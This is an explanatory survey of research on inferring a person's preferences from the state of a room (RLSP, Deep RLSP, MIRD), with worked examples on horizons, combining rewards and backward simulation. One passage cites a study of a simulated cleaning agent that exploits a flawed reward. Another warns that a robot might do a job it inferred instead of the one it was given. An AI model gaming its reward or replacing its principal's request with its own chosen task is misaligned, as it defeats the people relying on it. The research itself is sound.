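
RLSP performs worse when the assumed horizon is too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could be the start of almost any plan, so RLSP's estimate of what she wants remains uncertain.

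When the robot assumes Alice had more time than she did, the effect depends on the preference. An intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about it, since she seems to have avoided it for longer. The robot overestimates this preference and still protects the vase. But if it assumes she had 100 steps and finds only two apples in the basket, it concludes that she can't have cared much about apples.

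Another invented example shows how quickly the conclusion can turn. Suppose that in each round Alice chooses among five activities, one of which is to deliver an apple, and that each delivery is worth $w$ points to her while the other activities are worth nothing. She then delivers an apple with probability $e^w/(e^w + 4)$. The weight that best explains two deliveries is the one that makes this probability $2/T$:

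$$w = \ln \frac{8}{T-2}$$

The same basket of two apples gives different estimates of how much Alice likes harvesting, depending on how many rounds she had. With four rounds, the best estimate is about 1.4, so she likes harvesting. With ten, it is exactly zero, because someone choosing at random among five activities would deliver two apples on average. With 100, it is about −2.5, and Alice appears to have been avoiding the apple trees. A prior centred on zero would make these estimates less extreme, but it would not make the ten-round or 100-round estimate positive.

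Performance also declines in the battery world when the horizon is long. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in the train. Someone who wanted to run the train or get rid of the battery would not have waited so long, so no reward function explains this history well.

A designer who cares mostly about protecting things should therefore guess a long horizon. If the robot is meant to find jobs for itself, the designer has to get the horizon about right. This is harder because a single value of $T$ covers the whole room, where a vase may have stood on its table for years while the apple picking began this morning.

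Shah and colleagues found that with a wrong horizon, performance fell gradually towards what the specified reward would achieve alone, and they concluded that RLSP "does not hurt". In the orchard, where the specified reward is empty, the robot then gathers no apples. They also warned that the result may be specific to gridworlds. People make long, multi-stage plans, and a robot that sees the outcome of only part of such a plan might infer a bad reward, especially if it has a poor estimate of the state in which the plan began. They did not know how serious this problem would be.

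### How much five hand-built worlds can establish

The worlds are proofs of concept. They show that a single state can contain enough evidence to improve a robot's behaviour, and that an algorithm with an accurate model of the world can extract it. This is progress, because before 2019 the idea was plausible but had not been demonstrated. The last column of the table shows five successes in six, but this isn't a general success rate, because each row is one layout that the researchers designed to illustrate a point, including the one that RLSP fails.

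Newer gridworld studies have the same limitation. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) examines a simulated cleaning agent that exploits a flawed reward, and tests a remedy on one fixed arrangement of dirt, bin and starting position. The paper claims only that the problem occurs and the remedy works on that layout, and leaves open whether the remedy would transfer to other layouts without retraining. The results for RLSP are likewise best read as applying only to the environments tested.

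Each test world also favours the method it was built for. Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant has a hungry customer, but nobody has arranged the place to suit themselves, so RLSP would have no relevant evidence there. In every room in the 2019 paper, Alice has already been acting on her preferences. That is probably closer to a real house, but it is also the assumption RLSP depends on.

The task is easier still because each world comes with a short list of features that includes everything Alice cares about. RLSP only has to find the sign and rough size of a few weights. None of the five worlds tests what happens when something Alice values is missing from the list.

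Alice is also part of the design, and no real person acted in these rooms. The histories that RLSP considers come from the same Boltzmann-rational model that the experimenters had in mind when they set up the worlds. Real occupants forget things, share their rooms with others, and may be wrong about what their actions will lead to. The tests of the prior and the horizon change what RLSP assumes about the past, but not what it assumes about how Alice makes choices.

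A harder test might look like a benchmark for learning from demonstrations that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reuses from a different 2019 paper led by Shah. A program generates random grids with 14 by 14 walkable squares, seven of which carry a reward or a penalty. The simulated demonstrators include perfect, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, along with a noisy version of each. The score is the true return a planner gets using the inferred reward, as a percentage of what it would get using the true reward.

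These demonstrators provide recordings of what they did, so the benchmark doesn't test inference from a single state. An experimenter could adapt it without much difficulty by generating a thousand rooms, letting a short-sighted or overconfident Alice live in each for a while, and showing RLSP only the final state of each room. This would measure how often the inferred reward improves on the robot's instructions and how often it makes the robot do worse.

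## Combining the inferred reward with the instructions given

When Alice sends her robot to the purple door, she is asking for a change, because the robot isn't there yet. The reward that RLSP infers from her room is biased towards the status quo, so it conflicts with her instruction. RLSP may also infer a job from the state, such as picking apples, and Shah and colleagues warn that the robot might then do that job instead of the one Alice gave it.

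### Adding the two rewards

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues added the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the request counts. The invented scores for Alice's room show how sensitive the robot's choice can be to this weight. Over ten moments, the short path includes six moments at the purple door and eight with a broken vase, while the detour includes four at the purple door and none with a broken vase. Suppose RLSP infers a reward of −0.4 for each moment with a broken vase and 0.5 for each moment at Alice's own door, where the robot spends its first moment. Standing still then earns 5 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the detour earns only 4.5, so the robot stays where it is. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the robot takes the detour, which earns 6.5 points against 6.3 for the short path. With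 $\lambda = 2$, it takes the short path and breaks the vase, because that path earns 9.3 points against 8.5 for the detour.

The robot does what Alice wants only if $\lambda$ lies between 1.125 and 1.6. Better evidence widens this range. If RLSP infers −1.16 for the vase, as it did after ten passes in the earlier example, the upper limit rises to 4.64.

### Putting the request into the prior

RLSP normally starts from a bell curve centred on zero. Shah and colleagues also tried centring it on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, so that the reward RLSP returns already includes the request and can serve as the final reward.

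Using $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ to set the prior is another compromise between the two rewards, although it looks more principled than a sum because it resembles ordinary Bayesian updating. The prior assumes, before the robot looks at the room, that Alice's own reward is probably close to $\theta_{\text{spec}}$. That assumption is wrong in a predictable way, because people ask for what the state lacks. Someone who asks a robot to sweep a dirty floor has so far behaved like a person who doesn't care much about sweeping. The prior still has to make $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ probable, or the final reward would give the robot no reason to do the task. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ therefore sets the balance between the two rewards, as $\lambda$ does in the sum.

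Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in the vase room, the train world and the battery world. They varied $\sigma$ for both methods and kept $\lambda$ at 1 in the sum. They planned with three levels of randomness because a perfect planner's behaviour changes too abruptly to show small differences. The methods performed similarly, though there was some evidence that adding was slightly more robust. Adding also works when the request and the inferred reward use different features.

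A little algebra makes the similarity less surprising. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$. Where the search settles, the two final rewards are

$$\theta_{\text{sum}} = \theta_{\text{spec}} + \sigma^2 g(\theta_{\text{Alice}}), \qquad \theta_{\text{prior}} = \theta_{\text{spec}} + \sigma^2 g(\theta_{\text{prior}})$$

Both methods start from the request and add a correction from the observed state. They differ only in the weights at which they evaluate the gradient.

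### Why a deployed robot cannot set λ in the same way

Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for every method they compared, using simulated worlds whose true reward they had written. A robot in a real house can't be tuned this way because the true reward isn't known.

Lindner and Shah apply the weight $\lambda$ to the inferred reward instead of the request. They acknowledge that there is no clear way to set $\lambda$, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. In their test worlds, they knew that $\lambda = 0$ was wrong because the requests were designed to lead to bad behaviour. They therefore normalised the inferred reward and raised $\lambda$ from zero until the robot's behaviour changed.

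This would work in the room above, where the first change is from the short path to the detour. But a deployed robot has no way to detect whether the request it was given is faulty. If the house is on fire and Alice does want the fastest route, the same procedure raises $\lambda$ until the robot takes a slower one.

### Separating tasks from frame conditions

Part of the trouble in the example comes from the half point for Alice's own door. That weight describes where she was going, which is no reason for the robot to stay there. Shah and colleagues propose dividing $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ into a task part, such as going to that door, and frame conditions, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then maximise

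$$\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Without the half point, standing still earns nothing, and any positive $\lambda$ below 1.6 makes the robot take the detour. The upper limit remains, so the robot still needs a rough estimate of how much the vase matters relative to the errand.

Shah and colleagues did not implement the split, which needs more than one set of weights. They suggest modelling Alice as someone who pursues several subgoals, or the room as the work of several people with different goals. The frame conditions are then whatever stays constant while the tasks vary. For example, if three housemates walk to three different doors and none steps on the vase, not stepping on the vase is a frame condition, while reaching each door is a task.

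This rule would misclassify some preferences. If everyone in the house takes out the rubbish, that chore would look like a frame condition. If only one housemate is careful around her model ship, her care would look like a private task, so the robot might ignore the ship. The robot also has to infer from a single state who did what, or where one errand ended and the next began.

### When one of the sources must be wrong

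Sometimes the two rewards conflict even about the task. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but has almost always chosen cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may mean to eat healthily but give in at weak moments. Either way, at least one of the methods used to infer her preferences relies on a wrong assumption about her and produces a wrong result with high confidence, and the robot doesn't know which one.

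The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. If $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ are the two inferred rewards and $\theta^*$ is the true one, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto p(\theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta^*)$$

provided that the two sources err independently. When one of the models is wrong, every candidate for $\theta^*$ is very improbable according to one source or the other, and what survives the multiplication may be nonsense. Suppose that Alice's words support toast at 99 per cent, pasta at 1 per cent and cake at one in 100,000, and that her habits support the same figures with cake and toast swapped. Starting from equal odds, the robot concludes with 83 per cent confidence that she wants pasta.

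Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the robot retreat to a broader distribution, and they illustrate this with flights. An assistant can book Alice a flight for \$1 that takes nine hours, or pay \$2 for five hours, \$6 for two or \$9 for one. She has asked for the shortest flight, which becomes weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Adding the two makes a dollar exactly as bad as an hour, so the assistant books the \$2 flight without any sign that the evidence conflicted. If it instead treats every mixture of the two rewards as equally likely, each flight is best for some of them:

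| Flight | Best if an hour of Alice's time is worth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| \$1, nine hours | Less than \$0.25 | 12.5% |
| \$2, five hours | \$0.25 to \$1.33 | 46% |
| \$6, two hours | \$1.33 to \$3 | 22% |
| \$9, one hour | More than \$3 | 19% |

The \$2 flight is still the best guess, but it is more likely wrong than right, so the assistant has a reason to check with Alice before paying.

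### Four requirements and a method

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set four requirements for such a distribution. It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, because an error may have corrupted only some of the weights in each. It should include intermediate trade-offs, as with the flights. When both sources' rewards lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. For example, if both have the robot wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't need to ask about soap. Finally, the distribution should give about equal probability to the behaviours that the two rewards lead to.

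Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, on the assumption that it produced good behaviour in the environments where she tried it. MIRD draws one reward from the distribution in three steps:

1. Draw a number $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first reward with probability $b$ and otherwise the second.
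3. Run maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as though one person with one reward had produced it.

Repeating this builds up the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that the expected feature totals of every sampled reward are a mixture of the totals for the two original rewards. If both original rewards lead to the same total for soap, so does every sample. They also prove that following a sampled reward never yields less true reward, on average, than following the worse of the two originals, though this guarantee is modest because both may be poor.

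Because MIRD mixes behaviours, no reward it samples in Alice's room can make the detour the usual choice. The inferred reward leads to standing still, and the request leads to the short path, which breaks the vase. Any mixture of the two has eight moments with a broken vase for every six at the purple door. A cautious planner might still stop short of the vase, but it would have little reason to walk round it.

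A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates trajectories from every combination of the two rewards' weights. One combination takes the weight on the purple door from the request and the weight on vases from Alice, and drops the weight on her own door. It leads to the detour, so MIRD-IF finds the split between task and frame by brute force. But some of the other combinations lead through the vase. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from eight in this room to more than a million with twenty disputed features.

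Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods:

| Method | Keeps to agreed behaviour | Includes every combination of weights | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | If the rewards agree on all behaviour | No | No | No |
| Bell curve around their average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixtures of the two rewards | If the rewards agree on all behaviour | No | No | Roughly |
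| Mixtures of all combinations | If all combinations agree | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| One combination at random | If all combinations agree | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Feature by feature | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | If all combinations agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mixing the two rewards covered every trade-off between flights because there were only two features, and with more features it misses some. Adding the rewards can also go wrong even where the two sources agree. In one small example from the paper, optimizing either reward alone leads to a state with a certain property, but optimizing their sum leads to a state without it. If that property were an intact vase, a robot optimizing the sum would break the vase, even though it would have left it intact under either reward alone.

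### The kitchen experiments

The tests use a kitchen gridworld where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then the dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be reversed. The robot plans with a version of attainable utility preservation that penalizes only losses in its ability to obtain the rewards in the distribution. It applies this penalty when choosing its next action but not when scoring whole plans, so it can start a plan and pause before a step that would rule out something Alice may want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds.

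In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. If Alice certainly wants cake or toast, the robot should make dough. If either source may be wrong about any single weight, she might want neither, and the robot should save the flour. The robot made dough when using MIRD and saved the flour when using MIRD-IF. Neither choice is wrong, so a designer has to decide how far to trust the sources before choosing a method.

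Only one test used RLSP. The kitchen already contained a cake, from which RLSP inferred that cakes had a weight of about 0.1. A hand-written reward gave cakes a weight of 1. Every method except the bell curve led to another cake being made. The bell curve's mean weight for cake was about 0.55 and its standard deviation was about 0.71, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that Alice dislikes cake, although both original weights suggest that she likes it.

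Another test used unequal rewards, 1 for toast and between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The right behaviour is to make dough and stop. Adding the rewards produced toast every time. The toast reward was least likely to overwhelm the cake reward under MIRD and MIRD-IF. With these methods the robot sometimes did nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning can infer that Alice dislikes dough from a sample in which every trajectory makes toast.

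The last test is encouraging for RLSP, whose weights have a rather arbitrary scale, and MIRD needs no $\lambda$. But the evidence comes from one toy kitchen, and each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of computation in a larger environment.

### Recent work on several kinds of feedback

Recent Bayesian work has mostly gone back to multiplying likelihoods. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, using neural networks to approximate calculations too large to do exactly. The influence of each kind of feedback depends on a model of its noise, so the weights between kinds don't have to be set by hand. Larian and colleagues likewise explain all their feedback with one shared set of reward weights. Both approaches assume that any disagreement between sources is noise.

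The assumption improves performance when it holds. In a gridworld with a cliff, Baur and colleagues' method scored 100, while averaging separately learned rewards scored 55, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one scores 100. They also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time in two gridworlds. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the combined method kept at least 90 per cent of its score, whereas models that used only the corrupted kind kept between 22 and 79 per cent. Corrupted demonstrations did more damage, reducing the combined method's score to between 38 and 50 per cent of its former value.

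However, these faults were extra noise and miscalibration in simulated feedback about one true reward. No source consistently favoured a different outcome from the rest, such as cake when the others favoured toast, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would handle a real contradiction.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) does allow for disagreement. Each source judges by its own distorted version of the reward, and the resulting errors in its choice probabilities must add up to no more than a fixed limit. If a source's probabilities are off by 0.2 every time, the errors add up to 200 over a thousand comparisons. The model is therefore better suited to sources that are usually right than to a lasting gap between what Alice says and what she does.

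### Asking Alice

Alice can often resolve a conflict between the rewards herself. Shah and colleagues suggest that combining the rewards may be the wrong aim, and that the robot could tell her about a conflict and ask what she wants. But almost any request conflicts with a reward that favours the status quo, so a robot that asked about every conflict would ask about nearly every request. If it separated out the frame conditions first, it could ask fewer and better questions, such as whether the vase matters if it is in the way.

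A broad distribution helps the robot choose what to ask. The assistant with four flights could ask whether Alice prefers the \$2 flight or the \$6 one. Her answer rules out two of the four, and the assistant can decide between the other two with one more question.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, automate this kind of choice for a robot that has already seen demonstrations. The robot sorts features into those the person taught well, those she taught poorly and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person two movements that differ mainly in the poorly taught features, and tells her to concentrate on those. In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, a robot that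 adjusted its beliefs this way did up to 30.8 per cent better than one using standard active preference learning when it could ask only a few questions. In a user study, adjusting the beliefs and telling people which features to concentrate on each improved the inferred reward.

This approach works better when the robot lacks information than when its sources of information conflict. If Alice's words and her habits each support a confident answer, the robot sees no gap in what it has been taught, so it has no reason to ask. It would first have to notice the contradiction and consider a wider range of possible rewards, as MIRD does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed their distributions partly with such questions in mind, but left testing them for future work.

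The far-away vase's weight near zero is ambiguous because the robot doesn't know whether Alice cares about the vase. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in demonstrations. Its robot describes in plain language the features it is unsure about and asks for a new demonstration that focuses on them. In a study with a physical robot, this produced rewards closer to what people wanted than other ways of asking did. The paper also proposes first asking whether a feature matters at all, which is all Alice's robot needs to know about the vase.

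Instructions can be ambiguous too. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a language model to score how well each possible behaviour fits the instruction. The model can also write a single clarifying question that sets out the options. A robot could include the state of the room in this scoring, so that if it is told to "clear the table" and there is a half-finished jigsaw on it, the robot asks what to do.

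It also matters when the robot asks questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark that a robot should not ask about the colour of the walls when it is supposed to be baking a cake. Judging by their planner, a sensible time to ask is just before an action that would rule out something Alice may want. The robot could clear the cups without asking, and stop to ask when only the jigsaw is left.

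## Learning from a single state when the world is too large to enumerate

RLSP stores numbers for every state, so it can't handle a world with even forty breakable objects. Many robots' states can't be listed at all, because the angle and speed of each joint can take any value within a range. Lindner and Shah designed Deep RLSP for such cases. It keeps RLSP's gradient ascent, but uses neural networks to sample plausible pasts instead of summing over all of them, and learns features instead of relying on a hand-written list.

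### Simulating backwards

A program that simulates the future alternates between predicting what the person will do and predicting the state that results. Deep RLSP simulates the past with two models that run the other way. The *inverse policy* $\pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1})$ guesses which action Alice has just taken, given the present state. The *inverse dynamics* model $P^{-1}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$ guesses the state in which she took it. Repeating both guesses $T$ times from the observed state gives one possible history, which comes up with probability

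$$\prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1})\, P^{-1}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

If both models are accurate, each history appears among the samples in proportion to the weight RLSP would have given it, so a simple average over the samples can replace the weighted sum over every possible history.

The models need data, which in Lindner and Shah's experiments came from a simulated body moving at random, with no human involved. They used this data to train the inverse dynamics model and a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks of which one turns a state into a code and the other rebuilds the state from the code. The code supplies the learned features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $\theta^T \phi(s)$. After this preparation, the algorithm repeats five steps:

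1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to do well under the current weights $\theta$.
2. Run that policy, and train the inverse policy to guess each action from the state it led to.
3. Simulate $T$ steps backwards from $s_0$ many times, and average the feature totals.
4. Simulate $T$ steps forwards with the current policy, starting from the states where the backward simulations ended, and average those totals too.
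5. Change the weights by a small multiple $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\left[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\right] \right)$$

The inverse policy needs retraining in every round because it depends on what Alice is assumed to want. If she likes running, she will have reached a given state through different actions than if she likes standing still.

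A broken vase never mends, so if the vase is whole now, the backward simulations contain no broken vases. The forward simulations start from the same earlier states, but early in training they follow a policy that doesn't avoid breaking things. In the example with two passes and a weight of zero, they contain 1.25 broken states on average. Subtracting this from the backward average of zero gives −1.25, which is exactly the gradient that RLSP computes, so training lowers the weight on broken vases. As the weight falls, the simulated Alice takes more care, and the two averages move closer together.

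Deep RLSP can learn from its data that a broken vase stays broken, whereas RLSP has to be given that fact. But a robot that collected the data by moving at random around Alice's house would break the vase, so a simulator is more or less essential.

### What the approximations leave out

The update in step 5 is not quite the exact gradient, even with perfect models. For a single history, the exact gradient splits into two parts:

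$$\left(\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) - F_{-T}(s_{-T})\right) + \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \left(\mathbb{E}_{s'_{t+1}}\left[F_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\right] - F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\right)$$

The first part is what happened minus what the current policy would be expected to produce. The second part corrects for luck by comparing the average result of each action with its actual result. Lindner and Shah keep the first part and drop the second, which would require new simulations from every step of every history.

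In the earlier example of the vase that topples by itself, the correction is −0.9, which cancels the misleading 0.9. The correction is always zero in a deterministic simulator, so dropping it does not change the result. Anyone who used the method in a house would probably have to put it back, because the correction is not zero there.

Deep RLSP also loses information about the starting state, because its sampled histories end in whatever states the inverse models produce. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies*, point out that even a deterministic maze becomes uncertain when run backwards. Someone in a given square could have come from several neighbouring squares, and a model has to estimate which.

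The lost information does no harm when the vase is intact, but it does when the vase is broken. With two passes, an intact start and a weight of zero, the exact gradient was +0.42, because Alice must have broken the vase at some point. Suppose the vase was already broken in most of the random data, so that in nine out of ten backward simulations it was broken all along. The forward simulations from those states also contain only broken vases, so the difference is zero. Only the remaining tenth contribute, and the average gradient falls to about +0.04. The robot has lost almost all the evidence that Alice broke something, because its model doesn't include the fact that the vase started whole. Lindner and Shah also tried a heuristic that uses knowledge of the starting state when a designer has it.

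Lindner and Shah keep the reward linear in the learned features, because a free-form neural reward could simply favour $s_0$ itself. The autoencoder also guards against this because it is trained on random states before the robot observes $s_0$. States that resemble $s_0$ therefore tend to have similar codes, and the reward has to give them similar values. But the features that help reconstruct states are not necessarily the ones people care about. A hairline crack in the vase may hardly affect the reconstruction, so the code could leave it out.

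As a last compromise, Lindner and Shah start with a horizon of one step and lengthen it during training. Early on, the inverse policy imitates a simulated Alice whose wishes are more or less arbitrary, and a long backward simulation would mostly reproduce that mistake. In the vase example, a single pass already gives a gradient with the right sign, −0.5, so a short horizon can at least start moving the weights in the right direction.

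### Cheetahs, a hopper and a pole

The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers often train artificial bodies to walk. The "cheetah" is a flat, two-legged runner, the "hopper" has one leg, and the "inverted pendulum" is a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. For each body, Lindner and Shah first trained a policy on the true reward, such as a reward for running forwards. They then gave Deep RLSP only states from the middle of that policy's runs. Deep RLSP had to infer the goal from those states and learn to achieve it.

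The experiments used 1, 10 or 50 observed states, with three random seeds for each. The table gives the average true reward that Deep RLSP earned with the cheetah.

| Observed states | Running forwards | Running backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,591 | 5,730 |
| 10 | 6,917 | 7,917 |
| 50 | 6,078 | 7,588 |

A policy trained directly on the true reward for running forwards scored 13,236, so Deep RLSP reached about 35 per cent of that from a single state and about half from ten. The drop from ten states to fifty is probably noise, given only three seeds. These results are respectable for so little information. For comparison, Lindner and Shah note that an established method of learning from people's choices between video clips needs 750 comparisons to teach the cheetah to run forwards.

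Three other methods were tested on the same problem. One treated the observed states as waypoints. Another, generative adversarial imitation learning, is a standard imitation method that also received the actions. The third and simplest, feature matching, rewards the body for having the features of the observed state, without using inverse models or simulating the past. It was the most instructive comparison for the cheetah, scoring between 11,616 and 12,829 on running backwards, far above Deep RLSP.

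This is awkward for a paper about simulating the past, but there is a simple explanation. A MuJoCo state includes the velocity of every joint as well as its position, which Lindner and Shah acknowledge makes the task a little easier than it sounds. If the simulated cheetah is running backwards, a single state already shows it moving backwards at speed. An agent that tries to be in such states as often as possible will therefore run backwards, without having to infer how the cheetah got there.

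The pendulum gave the opposite result. Feature matching failed badly on it, while Deep RLSP did better, though well below the best possible score. The imitation method, which had access to actions, mastered it. An upright pole that is barely moving has no conspicuous features. It is remarkable because it would fall over if the cart did nothing, and a robot can discover this only by simulating what happens next. The pole resembles the vase in that careless behaviour would have changed the state of either one.

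Deep RLSP was scored on the hopper in two ways. It earned very little when a fall ended the run, but did much better when a fall only lost it points. This is probably because it had learned to move forwards but not to stay on its foot.

The running tasks hardly test the harder inference that Alice's room requires, from a result to the behaviour behind it. Their states come from the middle of an activity and show it going on, whereas a tidy room shows what is left after the activity has stopped. Its cups and chairs have no velocity, and Alice may have gone out. A fairer test would hide the velocities, or show the robot only how far the cheetah had got from its starting line, which would be more like finding two apples in a basket.

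In a second set of tests, no reward function was available. A program for discovering skills without supervision had produced one cheetah that balanced on its front leg and another that jumped. Lindner and Shah gave Deep RLSP one or a few states from each skill and judged the results by watching videos. From one state of the balancing cheetah, Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of the skill, although the head sometimes touched the ground and the balance was not very good. These tests seem closer to the original idea than the running tasks, because few behaviours leave a cheetah standing on one leg, just as few ways of crossing a room leave a house of cards standing. But they have no score, so it's difficult to say how well Deep RLSP did or how a simpler method would compare.

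Lindner and Shah also repeated the gridworld tests of Shah and colleagues to check their approximations. Those worlds are small enough for RLSP, the exact method, so the tests don't show that Deep RLSP can prevent side effects in environments where RLSP is too slow. The control tasks don't show this either, since they contain nothing to protect. Lindner and Shah describe learning constraints such as "don't break the vase" as a promising use that they did not focus on.

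### Where the method broke down

Each backward step starts from the previous guess, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, ten steps will pass without a serious error about 60 per cent of the time, and fifty steps about 8 per cent of the time. Lindner and Shah found that simulations longer than about ten steps were unhelpful because of errors.

In the standard version of the simulated cheetah, each step lasts a twentieth of a second, so ten steps let the robot look back only half a second. That may be enough to identify a gait. But the vase provided strong evidence only because Alice had crossed the room many times, which takes much longer. To use such evidence, the backward models would need much larger steps, such as a whole errand.

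Another difficulty is that Deep RLSP learns to predict backwards but relies on a simulator to predict forwards. A robot in a house has no exact simulator, so the natural next step is to learn the forward model too. Lindner and Shah tried this, but what the robot learned in the model did not transfer to the simulator that the model was meant to imitate.

The third failure is more worrying for anyone who wants the reward rather than the behaviour. When Lindner and Shah optimised some of the inferred rewards harder, the behaviour got worse. A plausible reason is that the algorithm corrects a reward only in states the current policy visits. If the agent never lies on its back and kicks during training, nothing lowers the reward for doing so, and a stronger optimiser may find that behaviour later. Training can therefore produce a decent policy and a reward that is right only near the states that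 policy visits.

This hardly mattered in the control tests, because the "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body and the policy could serve directly as the robot's behaviour. Lindner and Shah point out that this won't be so in a realistic application. Alice's household robot has a different body and a different task. It needs her reward to combine with her request and plan something she never did herself, but a reward of this sort is least reliable for such plans. Lindner and Shah also expected their simple methods for learning features and inverse models to fail in much larger environments and on real robots, but hoped that progress in model-based reinforcement learning would help.

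### What has followed since 2021

Few researchers have taken up the problem in this form. The work closest to it came from cognitive science. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, infer where someone is heading from a single snapshot. They score each possible goal $g$ by how likely it makes the snapshot $x$, adding up the paths $\pi$ that lead to the goal and pass through $x$:

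$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\pi \text{ through } x} \frac{p(\pi \mid g)}{|\pi|}$$

The path length $|\pi|$ appears because the snapshot is assumed to be equally likely to catch any moment of the journey. Suppose we see Alice in the hall. If she is going to the kitchen, she takes a four-step path through this spot with probability 0.8. If she is going to the study, she takes a ten-step path through it with the same probability. Dividing each probability by the path length gives scores of 0.2 and 0.08, so the kitchen is two and a half times as likely if both destinations were equally likely to begin with.

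An earlier method estimated such scores by simulating complete paths from possible starting points and discarding every path that missed the spot. On a seven-by-seven grid, it took over 300,000 simulated paths per goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the snapshot and trace paths backwards, a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp. They report comparable results from ten samples.

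Their backward steps need no learned inverse policy. The algorithm can choose the previous square in almost any way, as long as it multiplies the sample by the true forward probability and divides by the probability of its own choice. Suppose two squares could have come before the present one, and Alice would have stepped here from them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. An algorithm that picks between them by tossing a coin gives the samples weights of 1.6 and 0.2, which average 0.9, the correct sum. A poor way of choosing squares makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, whereas errors in Deep RLSP's inverse models carry over into the inferred reward. The algorithm does have to know the forward probabilities and be able to find the possible previous states, which is easy in a grid.

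Chandra and colleagues also remove the fixed horizon, which they say RLSP is highly sensitive to. At each backward step, their algorithm decides at random whether to continue, and it reweights the paths so that long ones still count correctly on average. The method can also include a prior over starting states, which Deep RLSP handles only with a heuristic, and it gives a probability for every goal instead of a single best answer.

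The claim about ten samples needs qualifying, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the task. The researchers measured how much probability the ten-sample estimate misplaced, taking a run of their own method with 1,000 samples as the truth. In the simple grid with two entrances, it misplaced under 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the older method, also with ten samples. In a harder task, where someone has left a half-spelled word in letter blocks, the figures were 36 and 98 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the new method's estimate still misplaced over a third of the probability, so it had not yet settled. The method's answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 participants.

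The setting is also narrower than Alice's room. Each simulated person is rewarded only for reaching one goal and stops there, and the algorithm considers the possible goals one at a time. This setup can't represent a preference such as keeping the vase intact on the way. The same simplification lets the algorithm do without a known horizon, because the start and goal determine the length of the journey. Alice's time in her room has no such endpoint, so a robot would still need some idea of how long she has lived there.

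Other researchers simulate backwards for different purposes, though Höftmann and colleagues call backward models a small part of the literature on learned world models. They train a system to run a maze in reverse from a given goal state. It collects backward paths from the goal and imitates the shortest routes it finds among them. In a maze of 20 squares by 20, policies for a single goal reached it from 88 to 93 per cent of positions. *Looking Backward* (2024) objects that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backward model and has been tried only in fairly simple mazes. Deep RLSP also depends heavily on the quality of its backward model.

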